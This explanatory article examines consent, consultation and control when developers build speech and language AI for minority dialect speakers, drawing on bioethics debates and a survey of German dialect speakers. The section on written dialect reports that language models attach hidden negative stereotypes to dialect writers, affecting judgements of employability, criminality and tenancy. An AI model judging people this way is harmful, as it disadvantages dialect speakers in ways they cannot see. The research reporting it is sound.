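# Community consent and stakeholder input in designing AI for minority dialect speakers

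## Why dialect speakers are asked to take part

Speech recognisers, chatbots and other language systems often work worse for people who speak a minority dialect. To narrow the gap, developers need recordings and text from these speakers, and they need speakers to judge whether the next version is better. Both tasks require the speakers' permission and raise the question of how much say the speakers should have in what gets built.

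### Dialects and their rules

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular grammar, sounds and vocabulary. The standard variety is the one used in schools, offices and most published text, and developers build most AI systems around it. Speakers of a minority dialect have less power or prestige than speakers of the standard variety, even if they are numerous. For example, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 80 to 90% of Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a minority dialect.

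An AAE speaker may say "he a pastor" where the standard variety has "he's a pastor". This omission follows a rule. Speakers leave the verb out only where the standard variety would let them shorten it, so no fluent speaker ends a sentence with "I know what he", just as nobody ends one with "I know what he's". AAE also uses "be" for habits, so "she be working" means that she usually works, while "she working" means that she is at work now. Speakers of the standard variety need an extra word, such as "usually", to express this difference. Speakers of Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that most Indigenous people in Australia use, can also leave out "is". They use "deadly" as praise and "mob" for a person's family or people.

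Linguists call dialects rule-governed because of regularities like these. Children learn the rules without lessons, and speakers notice when an outsider breaks them. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 publications, points out that decades of research have shown AAE to be rule-governed. Yet schools and employers still often treat the dialect as bad English.

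Many speakers therefore code-switch, changing from one variety to another to suit the listener. They may shift towards standard forms with a stranger, so researchers who record dialect have to allow for this. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public archive, holds more than 220 interviews with speakers of African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only 48 of them, all with an African American interviewer who was close to the speaker.

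### How speech recognition is scored

Speech recognition is software that turns speech into written words. It learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and it tends to do best on the kinds of speech that those recordings contain most. To test it, a person first writes down what the speaker said. This is the reference transcript. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

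Suppose a speaker says "she be working at the store" and the machine writes "she been working at a store". Two of the six words are wrong, so the error rate is 33%. The first mistake changes the sentence's meaning and the second hardly matters, but both count equally toward the error rate. The error rate also depends on how the transcriber chose to spell dialect words.

### The measured gap

The best-known measurement, now dated, comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

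Dialect seems to explain a good part of the gap in that test, though region and recording conditions could account for some of it, since the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues counted AAE features in a sample of the clips and found that errors rose with the count. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest such features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% and 15% for white speakers at the two Californian sites.

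The gap came mostly from pronunciation, since it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. When a speaker drops the last consonant of "test", the system writes "tess", and when a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin", it writes "pin". Grammar also plays some part. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) cites earlier work in which Google's speech recogniser handled the habitual "be" poorly.

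Newer speech recognition systems make far fewer mistakes, but their error rates still differ between groups of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings in which Americans of different ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of three to one, compared with just under two to one in 2020. On Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, close enough that the difference could be chance.

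These percentages cannot be compared with those of 2020, since prompts read aloud are easier to recognize automatically than conversation. They also do not measure dialect directly, because Ginjala and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity, not all Black Americans speak AAE, and the shared sentences leave no room for a speaker's own grammar. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked with the same collection and warn that careless comparisons of groups can produce false conclusions. They advise analysts to take every recorded variable into account.

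The gap may not close by itself, since newer systems have not consistently narrowed it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent that fared worst. The average difference ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one system to a later one.

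Metzger and colleagues trace this to what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports addressed accent diversity at all, whereas every developer tested mainstream American English. Developers therefore notice at once when a new model gets worse at the standard variety, but may never notice the same decline in other varieties. Most of the accents in the study are those of second-language speakers, so it is weak evidence about AAE specifically, but it is good evidence against waiting for performance to improve.

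*Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai, van Hell and Lipski, 2025) tested how well DARLA, a research tool, identifies vowels (not whole words) in Appalachian English, which is spoken in a mountain region of the eastern United States. People from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania were recorded reading two short texts. DARLA made more errors on the Tennessee speakers, and 50.2% of those errors came from the Southern Vowel Shift, a regular pattern in which southern speakers pronounce a whole set of vowels differently.

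DARLA is not a current commercial product, but a spot-check with a newer system suggests that the errors persist, according to a notice for a seminar on the study, the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026). Lai has since gone back to interviews with the same speakers. Those who described adjusting or suppressing their accent still triggered errors, largely because of vowel shifts. It seems that people can change the words and features they notice but can hardly change their vowels. If that holds up, these speakers cannot follow advice to "speak clearly".

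### What speakers report

Error rates don't measure what it is like to be misunderstood by a machine. Cunningham and colleagues examined this experience among AAE speakers in 2024. According to Sandoval and colleagues' summary, these speakers do "invisible labor" to make machines understand them, adapting their speech in advance, and come away frustrated and alienated.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of minority dialects about such experiences. The participants lived in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast, and included Black, Creole, Caribbean and Native American people. About 83% repeated themselves when a system failed. In Atlanta, 58% changed how they spoke or code-switched, and a participant on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant. More than half of all participants (53.5%) reported cultural,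 ethnic or racial exclusion.

Many participants blamed themselves when the technology failed. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one Atlanta participant said. A participant in Tucson, whose first language is Navajo, said their first thought after a failure was always "what am I doing wrong", even though they also said the technology was not made for people like them.

Liang and Wassink's survey did not use a random sample (some of the Atlanta participants came from a conference of Black engineers) or a comparison group of standard speakers, who also sometimes repeat themselves to machines. About half the participants selected "stop using technology" as a coping strategy. Since all of them also reported using voice technology regularly, many presumably gave up on a task or a product rather than on speech recognition altogether. The participants' self-blame is harder to explain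 away, and measuring error rates would not have revealed it.

### Prejudice against written dialect

A system can also understand a dialect well and still be biased against its speakers. Linguists have long tested people for this bias with "matched guises", in which listeners hear the same content in two varieties and rate the speaker of each. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to large language models in 2024. The models attached negative stereotypes to writers of AAE even when race was not mentioned, and this prejudice affected their judgements of employability and criminality. Sandoval and colleagues report that training with human feedback, which developers use to make models polite and harmless, had not removed the prejudice.

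Later models still have this problem. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji gave ten openly available models the same sentences in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and examined how each model described the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models linked different dialects to different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of spoken English in which Chinese and Nigerian speakers read the same script as American and British ones but got lower scores from Google's and OpenAI's models.

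In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah argues that any difference in the models' descriptions must come from the dialect, because each sentence meant the same in all four versions. That inference depends on accurate translations, which only a fluent speaker can check. Abdullah also explains that ordinary testing misses the bias because it lies in the probabilities that a model gives to words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible", and need not appear in the text that the model writes. A panel of dialect speakers who read a chatbot's replies could therefore find nothing wrong with a model that ranks them below other applicants, so asking speakers to judge the output can't replace a test that compares these probabilities across dialects.

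### Three roles and three reasons

Dialect speakers may be users, who talk or write to the system and live with the results; contributors, who give speech or text for building it; or raters, who judge its output. The same person can do all three, but the interests differ. A user mainly wants the system to work, whereas a contributor's voice stays in a dataset long after the recording session, and a rater does skilled work for somebody else's product. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans, as users, where they would want a chatbot to write AAE, and had 228 raters judge machine-written samples. The people interviewed for CORAAL were contributors because their words served as examples for the models, although they did not take part in the study itself. Koenecke and colleagues had already used CORAAL recordings to test commercial speech recognisers.

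Developers have three reasons to involve speakers. The most obvious is that speakers know things developers do not. They can tell a habitual "be" from a mistake, or friendly talk from an insult. Cunningham and colleagues note in their 2025 review that annotators (people who label data for training) may mislabel AAE when they do not know it, and that annotators were less likely to mark AAE tweets as offensive when researchers had drawn their attention to race. Speakers also know what they want, which outsiders do not always guess correctly. Many of Sandoval's respondents, for example, preferred the standard variety for formal business. However, if Lai is right about vowels, speakers can report that a machine misheard them but often cannot say which sound caused the error.

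Speakers are also the people harmed by an error in a medical dictation or a low score from a tenant-screening tool, and they may never learn that their dialect had anything to do with it.

Finally, people do not keep using products they distrust. Liang and Wassink cite research in which about 76% of those who found voice assistants too much work and worry said they would never return to them. But people who distrust a product may still be willing to help improve it, which is useful to developers and easy for them to abuse. In Liang and Wassink's own survey, 75.5% of respondents would give voice samples to improve recognition, and only 6.6% said no.

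These reasons support different amounts of participation. A developer who only wants knowledge of the dialect could hire two or three linguists who speak it. Distrust gives developers a commercial reason to involve speakers only when people can stop using the product, which a tenant facing a landlord's software cannot do. Even then, speakers bear the consequences, which is the best reason for letting them refuse.

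How much power dialect speakers get depends on whether a project offers consultation, consent or control. In consultation, a developer asks for their views but makes the final decision. Liang and Wassink, for example, asked the Seattle Black Community Advisory Board to comment on their questionnaire and revised it in response. Consent is permission for a stated use, and it is meaningful only if people can refuse. Individuals give it for their own speech, while community consent has to come from someone entitled to decide for the group. Whoever has control continues to decide who may use the data and for what, as Howard University, a historically Black university, does with a dataset of AAE speech. A project can have signed consent from every contributor and still give the community no control. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 31 papers from machine learning and language processing and found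 none in which a community defined fairness or led an audit.

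## Who can consent on behalf of a dialect community

An AAE speaker can consent to recordings of their own voice, but it is much less clear who could give or refuse permission for AAE speakers as a group. Most dialect communities have no membership roll, borders or elected body. It is also unclear where one community ends and another begins. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many places one variety blends into the next, and that a single text may not belong clearly to any of them. Language technologists nonetheless usually assume that languages and dialects have clear boundaries and agreed names.

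Medical ethicists have debated the same problem since the 1990s, mostly in genetics, where a finding about a few people can reflect on everyone related to them. Most of the theory of community consent comes from that debate.

### Harm that individual consent cannot prevent

The Havasupai are a tribe of several hundred people who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University. Many believed the samples were for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the form they signed covered "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration into the Americas. A member of the tribe found out in 2003, and lawsuits followed. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood.

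Some of this harm came from a poor consent process, and a clearer form might have prevented it. The rest did not depend on what any one donor understood. A finding about inbreeding or schizophrenia reflects on every Havasupai, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins in the canyon. Members could not avoid either harm by refusing to give blood. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* (an IRB is a US research ethics board) argues that people also cannot opt out of group harms from research on large datasets, even when the consent process warns them of those harms.

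Removing participants' names does not rule out harm to their community. In *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012) give the example of genetic studies of breast cancer in Ashkenazi Jews. Anonymity protects the participants, but a publication that names the community can make readers think Ashkenazi Jews in general are prone to the disease, and so lead to discrimination.

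Suppose a hundred AAE speakers agree to record themselves for a speech recogniser, and the company later uses the recordings to train software that guesses a caller's race. That software would affect every AAE speaker who phones a business using it, including those who never agreed to be recorded. Tsosie, Yracheta and Dickenson (2019), in *Overvaluing individual consent ignores risks to tribal participants*, object to genomic studies that rely on individual consent from tribal members living away from their communities, because in a small group the risks fall on the whole tribe. AAE has millions of speakers, so a finding about the dialect is less directly linked to any one of them. But a dialect, unlike genes, is audible to a stranger in the first sentence of a phone call.

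### When a group can give permission

In the most influential answer, *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) argue that the protection due to a community depends on what kind of community it is. They list the features that matter for research, sort communities into types by those features, list the possible protections, and work out which features each protection requires. They conclude that some communities should be both consulted and asked for consent, others should only be consulted, and others need no protection beyond what individuals already have.

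A community can consent only if it has a legitimate political authority, such as a legislature, a mayor or a tribal council, that can make binding decisions for its members. Consultation requires much less, and a shared history or culture can be enough. The Havasupai met the requirement for consent because they had a tribal council, which could approve a project or sue over one. A dialect community seldom has a similar authority.

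Gallo and colleagues discuss trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. Researchers in these trials often ask a "gatekeeper" for permission on behalf of everyone else. Coaches, school principals and swimming-pool managers have served as gatekeepers. According to Gallo and colleagues, a gatekeeper may give a community's permission only if they have legitimate authority over the people concerned and that authority covers the decision at hand. Researchers can check both conditions. Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected are broadly satisfied with the gatekeeper making these decisions, so researchers have to ask ordinary members as well as leaders.

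If either condition fails, researchers should not ask the gatekeeper for permission or rely on it to go ahead, because a signature from someone without authority makes the community look protected when it isn't. Even when a community has given valid permission, researchers still need the consent of each participant.

That leaves consultation, which covers how researchers should do a study, not whether they may do it. They still cannot simply ignore the answers. Gallo and colleagues cite Dickert and Sugarman's view that it is "disingenuous" to consult people without intending to take their advice, and that strong objections carry moral weight.

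One example from Gallo and colleagues resembles the situation of AAE speakers. An HIV-prevention study covered women in 18 low-income housing developments in five American cities. The results could have stigmatised all the residents, yet nobody had authority to decide for them. Gallo and colleagues conclude that asking for the community's permission would have been wrong, and that the researchers were right to hold focus groups with tenants' organisations, health workers and political leaders. The housing managers could only give permission to use the buildings. Similarly, a university that holds dialect recordings can make decisions about its archive but not about the dialect itself.

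### Objections to asking the group

Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, argues that group permission is impossible to obtain and would protect nobody. Population geneticists study demes, groups of people who tend to have children with one another. Nobody can identify a deme before the research begins, and a deme has no moral standing of its own. Researchers could instead ask a tribe or an ethnic group, but doing so would expose that group to risks that its approval cannot protect it from. Juengst concludes that individuals may have to protect the groups they care about, and that scientists may have to warn them of the need. A companion article, *Group identity and human diversity* (1998), adds that group rights in genomics would wrongly suggest that social groups have a genetic basis.

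That last worry does not apply to dialects. People learn a dialect from one another and recognise others who speak it, so a dialect community is already a social group, even if its boundaries are blurred. The objection that approval protects nobody is harder to answer, because a body that refused permission for one dataset would bind only one developer, and others could still train on the AAE in public archives and on the web. Juengst's fallback takes little effort, and developers can adopt it whatever else they do. Before people record anything, the developer can tell them what the recordings might mean for other speakers of the dialect, so that they can consider this when deciding whether to take part.

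Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, accepts that communities have a right to decide what happens among them, but argues that in a democracy they already exercise it through elections and laws. Steel rejects the idea that everyone at risk must consent. A person who moves into an upstairs flat makes noise for the neighbour below, and a driver puts pedestrians at a tiny risk, but neither has to ask first. If every bystander had a veto, almost no research could take place. A community as a whole may set rules for such risks by law, so on Steel's view researchers who obey the law already have its permission. Further contact with the community can improve a study, but its purpose is not to obtain consent.

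An obvious objection is that democracies often neglect minorities. Steel argues that only severe failures should cancel a government's authority over research, because otherwise neglect would also cancel its authority over taxes, zoning and food safety. Steel also doubts that "the community" has a natural boundary. In a French trial, for example, gay men took an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The outcome affected the interests of gay men outside the trial, but also those of anyone else who might catch resistant bacteria.

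This is a strong argument against giving any one group a general veto, but it is less convincing when applied to speech technology. Medical trials go through ethics review under detailed public rules, but American research rules mostly cover work that has federal funding or supports an application to sell a drug or device. A company that records dialect speakers for its own product usually falls outside them. Steel holds that general law is enough until a legislature asks for more. But legislators have probably never considered dialect data, so a developer's compliance with the law is weak evidence of what the speakers would have chosen.

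Steel also considers groups that no government can speak for, and compares them to an unconscious patient without relatives. Doctors wait if the patient will soon wake and the choice depends on personal values, but they treat the patient if delay would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment. On this reasoning, research on reflective roof coatings, which keep houses cool in hot countries, could go ahead, since hardly anyone thinks people should suffer from heat.

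Developers can more safely assume consent for some dialect tools than for others. Few speakers of African American English (AAE) would object to repairing a medical dictation system that mishears them, because few people want a wrong medical record. But many of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed preferred the standard variety for formal business, so a developer building a chatbot that writes AAE cannot assume that speakers would approve and has to ask them.

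### Deciding who belongs

A developer seeking a dialect community's consent must first decide who belongs to it. The usual criteria are ancestry, linguistic features and self-identification.

Ancestry is easy to record because many surveys already ask about it, and it identifies the people whom race-guessing software would harm, but it is a poor guide to which dialect someone speaks. Not all Black Americans speak African American English. In Germany, a child of Turkish parents may grow up speaking Swabian, and a Berliner whose grandparents spoke Swabian may speak only standard German.

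Defining the community by linguistic features is closer to what an engineer needs, since speech recognisers fail on particular vowels and sentence patterns. But finding those features requires recording and analysing people's speech, so speakers would count as members only after handing over the data they were supposed to have a say about. Juengst's problem with demes is the same. People who code-switch in front of a stranger would be left out, and an outsider would decide how many uses of the habitual "be" make someone a member. Researchers can also create a group that does not exist outside their analysis, a danger that Bioethics Today raises about data research generally. For example, sharing the Southern Vowel Shift does not by itself make a set of Tennessee speakers a body that could agree to anything.

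Self-identification leaves the decision to the speakers. Its main weakness is stigma, because people whose teachers called their dialect bad English may not want to claim it. Many speakers have never heard the linguists' name for it. A question such as "do you talk differently at home from how you talk at work?" would probably find more of them than "do you speak African American English?"

No single definition of a dialect community suits every purpose. Self-identification is the best basis for deciding who has a say, because it does not require people to provide recordings first. But to test whether a speech recogniser works, a developer needs speakers who use the dialect features that cause errors. If the risk is racial profiling, Black Americans who do not speak African American English also have reason to be heard.

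### What three communities can give

Aboriginal English speakers have the best prospect of community consent, though only locally. Some Aboriginal communities have recognised bodies, such as land councils and community-controlled health services. These easily meet the condition of having authority over the people concerned, at least where members support them, but they may not meet the condition that their authority covers the decision at hand. A body that members trust with land or a clinic does not necessarily have a mandate over their English, so a developer has to ask members whether it does. If they say yes, the body can give or refuse permission for recordings made in that community.

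A body that represents one Aboriginal nation cannot give permission for Aboriginal English as a whole, which people from many nations speak across Australia. Most Indigenous Australians live in cities and towns, often far from the body that represents their family's country. Tsosie and colleagues' argument about tribal members who live elsewhere suggests that a developer who records such speakers should not treat them simply as individuals with no ties to a community, but it does not settle which body to approach. For the variety as a whole, developers can realistically consult an advisory committee, which can say what would offend and what would help but cannot bind every speaker.

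Developers can consult AAE speakers but cannot obtain their consent as a community. Universities, professional associations and local advisory boards stand in for the community, and some know a great deal about it, but AAE speakers have not authorised any of them to decide on their behalf. Howard University can set terms for the dataset it controls, but this does not give it authority over decisions for AAE speakers as a whole. A developer who wrote that "the Black community approved" a product because a university had signed a contract would be claiming a permission that nobody could give.

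The organizations for speakers of German dialects are mostly heritage societies, which put on plays, publish dictionaries and promote the dialect in schools. Low German also has a council that represents its interests to government, the Bundesraat för Nedderdüütsch, though speakers do not elect its delegates. Members of such groups are likely to be enthusiasts who may care more about traditional vocabulary than about whether an automated phone line can recognize a farmer's speech. Developers can consult these groups, but the input will be limited, so they should also consult speakers who belong to no society.

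Most of the German experts interviewed for *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* thought that elected representatives at the right level of government could decide on health policy experiments, provided the benefits outweighed the risks. A German state parliament could perhaps decide in the same way on a publicly funded dialect archive. But it answers to all the state's residents, many of whom do not speak the dialect, and dialects cross state borders. Low German extends over several northern states, and Bavarian continues into Austria. A parliament can therefore give a project public authorisation, but it cannot consent for the speakers. If the tool is harmless, such as a dictation system that stores nothing, individual consent from the people who record their voices may be enough.

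### Choosing representatives and handling dissent

Even a legitimate leader can misjudge what people want. Gallo and colleagues cite evidence that community leaders' views are generally a poor substitute for those of individual members. A developer should therefore treat a leader's answer as one piece of evidence and compare it with what speakers say when nobody senior is present.

Representatives may also come forward uninvited. Steel describes two trials planned in the early 2000s, in Cambodia and Cameroon, to test whether a drug could prevent HIV infection. In Cameroon, the funders had designed the trial after extensive research with women likely to enrol. They would not identify the women, to protect their privacy, so outsiders could not see that anyone had consulted them. Two members of a local organisation joined with the activist group ACT UP Paris to attract press coverage. In Cambodia,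 a sex workers' union made demands for its members, including insurance after the trial. Some of the activists' concerns were sound, but others were false, such as the claim that the consent forms existed only in English. Both governments cancelled the trials.

The union had members and could fairly speak for them. It is less clear whom the activists in Cameroon represented, and the women who had helped design the trial had no public voice. This kind of treatment later proved effective, so the cancellations probably harmed women who would have wanted it. A dialect project can avoid part of this problem if it and the people it consults agree on what it may publish about them, so that critics can see who took part and what those people objected to.

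Some ethicists would give several bodies a veto. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* describes malaria trials in Mali, where researchers sought consent in steps, starting with the community. It recommends that researchers identify unofficial decision-makers as well as official ones, and argues that consent is valid only if every social unit they consult agrees. This protects people whom the official leaders ignore, but it also makes refusal much more likely. If five bodies each had an independent 90% chance of approving a project, all five would approve it only 59% of the time.

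If a community's leaders approve a project and a member does not, the member can decline to record anything. It is harder when leaders refuse and members want to take part. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* says that community consent could be a precondition, in which case the refusal stands. But *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* reports that in a Yoruba community in Nigeria with a traditional ruler, 80% of researchers, three of the community elders (75%) and 60% of some focus-group participants thought individuals were free to decide about joining, whatever the ruler approved. The study was small and concerned stored medical samples. Still, if members of a community with an acknowledged ruler want to decide for themselves, a heritage society or a university has little claim to decide for speakers who never chose it.

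### The right to refuse recognition

Consent means little if a community cannot refuse. Smart and colleagues ask developers to respect communities that do not want to share data or have their language digitised. They base this partly on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises Indigenous peoples' right to protect their cultures. The declaration gives Aboriginal communities a basis for refusing that speakers of AAE and German dialects do not have, although speakers of any dialect can refuse as individuals. Smart and colleagues also suggest that a community may have more use for affordable internet or better typing tools than for the latest chatbot.

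Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that some speech should not be machine-recognised at all. They use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which a community prefers that a system not recognise or record certain speech, because of cultural protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance. This concern is serious because a model that accurately transcribes a grandmother's voicemail can also transcribe a monitored phone call, and poor recognition may have protected people who already feel watched.

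The same paper also counts it as a harm when speakers find their language missing from a recognition system's supported list. The two positions are consistent if what matters is who made the choice. A company that leaves out a dialect to save money harms its speakers, while speakers who keep a ceremony away from microphones are exercising control. Cunningham and colleagues say that communities should decide when systems listen, but they don't say who decides for a community when its members disagree.

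That disagreement is likely to be common. Most of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed were willing to give voice samples to improve speech recognition. This doesn't mean they would approve of every use, but a body that refused speech recognition for a whole dialect would probably overrule most of the people it claimed to protect. The refusal would most harm those who cannot switch to the standard variety. If Lai is right that speakers can hardly change their vowels, this includes many people who try to switch.

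There is also a technical obstacle, because a recogniser that ignored AAE while transcribing everything else would first have to detect it. The system would then be sorting callers by dialect, which speakers have reason to fear. If AAE were left out of the training data instead, the system would still transcribe it, but with more errors, and a wrong transcript of a monitored call may be more dangerous to the speaker than an accurate one.

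Refusal works better when it applies to a particular occasion or use. A community can keep a ceremony or a set of stories out of a dataset, and a recognised local body can enforce this for recordings made under its authority. Cunningham and colleagues list several such measures, including limits on how long a company keeps speech, restrictions on later reuse, and release checklists that specify when a system should not run. A developer could promise AAE speakers that it will not license its recogniser for monitoring prison calls, and write that promise into its contracts. Speakers who want to dictate text messages would still have a recogniser that works for their dialect.

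## Surveying speakers about the tools they want

Before building anything, developers can ask dialect speakers which tools they want. Ramponi points out in *Language Varieties of Italy* that most of Italy's local varieties are mainly spoken. Interest in them usually centres on preserving culture, learning the language and passing it on to the next generation, whereas engineers tend to assume that a dialect with little written text needs more text and more text tools.

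*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 327 speakers of German dialects about 13 possible tools, from voice assistants to spellcheckers. The survey shows how to ask speakers what they want, and also how their answers can mislead.

### Population and recruitment

A survey's population is the group the developer wants to learn about. Blaschke and colleagues chose speakers of German dialects and closely related regional languages, in any country. Respondents decided for themselves whether they counted as speakers. The first question was "Can you speak a German dialect?", and the questionnaire ended for the 16 who said no.

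The introduction used several German words for "dialect", because the usual word differs by region. Even people from the same area may use different names for what they speak. *Saar-Voice* (Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) recorded nine people for a collection of speech from the Saarbrücken area, and they gave five names. Liang and Wassink started their questionnaire with an open-ended question, "How would you describe the way that you speak?", instead of a fixed list of names.

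Sandoval and colleagues instead required participants to be Black American adults who were familiar with AAE, a looser condition than speaking it. That suits a question about how a chatbot should address Black customers, but it would suit a survey about dictation less well, because people who don't speak the dialect aren't affected when software mistranscribes it.

Next, the developer has to reach speakers. Blaschke and colleagues put their questionnaire online for three weeks and advertised it through acquaintances, social media, mailing lists and dialect societies. They reached 441 people, of whom 327 spoke a dialect and finished the questionnaire. This is a convenience sample: people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. Nobody was paid, so those with strong feelings about dialects or technology had the most reason to take part. Almost half the respondents were in their twenties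 or thirties, and 35% were active in preserving their dialect.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 members of a standing panel about AI, and the results represent all adults in the United States. A dialect project can seldom do the same, because there is no list of speakers to sample at random. It could, however, pay to add a few questions to a national survey to learn at least speakers' ages and where they live. This is feasible for some dialects, since Blaschke and colleagues cite a representative survey of Low German from 2016.

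Asking respondents how they found the survey takes almost no effort. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* includes this question, and so does a 2025 survey of 76 Bavarian speakers in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), which recruited through seven channels and found most of its respondents through Reddit. If members of heritage societies and Reddit users give very different answers, the overall average depends mostly on how many of each responded.

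The language of a questionnaire also affects who can answer it. A German questionnaire excludes few dialect speakers in Germany, because nearly all of them read Standard German. But an English or French questionnaire about Haitian Creole excludes people who speak only the creole, and they have the most to gain from tools that work in it.

### Writing the questions

Few people have an opinion on "speech-to-text" until they know what it is, so Blaschke and colleagues explained each technology in a sentence or two, with a familiar example such as automatic subtitles. They also asked separately about dialect input, where the system processes the dialect, and dialect output, where it writes or speaks it. A single question about "an assistant for your dialect" would have hidden their main finding, which was that attitudes to the two differed.

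Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "yes, absolutely" to "no, I don't think this is useful", or said that they could not judge. They could also add comments. Most respondents (80%) finished the questionnaire within 15 minutes.

Blaschke and colleagues acknowledge that the scale gives respondents no way to say that a tool would do harm. Somebody who rejects a dialect spellchecker may not need one, or may believe that it would push everyone towards one town's version of the dialect. A developer could still offer the spellchecker as an option if people merely didn't need it, but those worried about its effect on the dialect would object to it existing at all. A scale from "very harmful" to "very useful", with "makes no difference" in the middle, would distinguish the two responses.

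Another weakness is that people may call a tool useful because it would help someone else. A bilingual office worker may favour a dialect assistant for a grandparent's sake but never use it. Blaschke and colleagues also considered asking "Would you use it if it existed?", but left the question out to keep the survey short and because they doubted people could answer it accurately. Their results give some reason for caution, since only 31% said they would speak or write their dialect more often if they had suitable tools.

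The extra question is probably worth the time if it is about a past event. People can answer "When did a device last misunderstand you, and what were you trying to do?" from memory, which is easier than predicting. Their answers also show which tasks to fix.

### What German dialect speakers wanted

The table gives the share of respondents in favour of each tool and its average score, where 1 means useless and 5 means useful. The last column leaves out the respondents who were active in dialect preservation.

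| Tool | In favour | Average, everyone | Average, without activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| Dialect speech to written Standard German | 61% | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| Dialect speech to written dialect | 58% | 3.38 | 3.24 |
| Chatbot that understands written dialect | 52% | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Translation from dialect to Standard German | 52% | 3.17 | 3.00 |
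| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| Written dialect read aloud | 47% | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% | 2.76 | 2.59 |
| Spellchecker for the dialect | 25% | 2.38 | 2.08 |

Three further kinds of translation scored between 2.39 and 2.73. The least popular was translation from a foreign language into the dialect.

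No tool pleased everyone, and 20% of respondents opposed even the favourite, the assistant that understands dialect. The averages can hide such divisions. Respondents were evenly split on search engines, with 43% in favour and 43% against, but the average score of 2.94 looks like indifference. Some said they would rather type a search in Standard German, while others wanted to look up dialect words that have no Standard German equivalent.

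More respondents opposed spellcheckers (59%) than any other tool. A spellchecker needs a correct spelling to check against, and 65% of respondents did not want their dialect to have a standard spelling, even though about two thirds write it at least occasionally and 57% use it in text messages. Several explained that their spelling should show exactly how people talk where they live, and that a program that "corrected" it to an arbitrary version would annoy them.

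### Why speakers prefer input to output

Support for voice assistants fell from 71% to 48% when the assistant would answer in dialect as well as understand it, and support for chatbots fell from 52% to 34%. Spelling explains part of the drop. Oberkircher and colleagues list at least five ways to write the Saarbrücken form of "there is", including "es gebbd" and "es gäbt". A system that reads dialect can learn to accept all five, but a system that writes it has to pick one spelling, which will look wrong to people who use another. In the German survey, respondents who favoured a standard spelling also tended to be more positive about dialect output.

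The same difficulty applies to words and sounds. Several respondents worried that a machine would not reproduce their own dialect accurately enough. Someone from one valley may find it odd if a machine meant to speak their dialect uses a neighbouring valley's.

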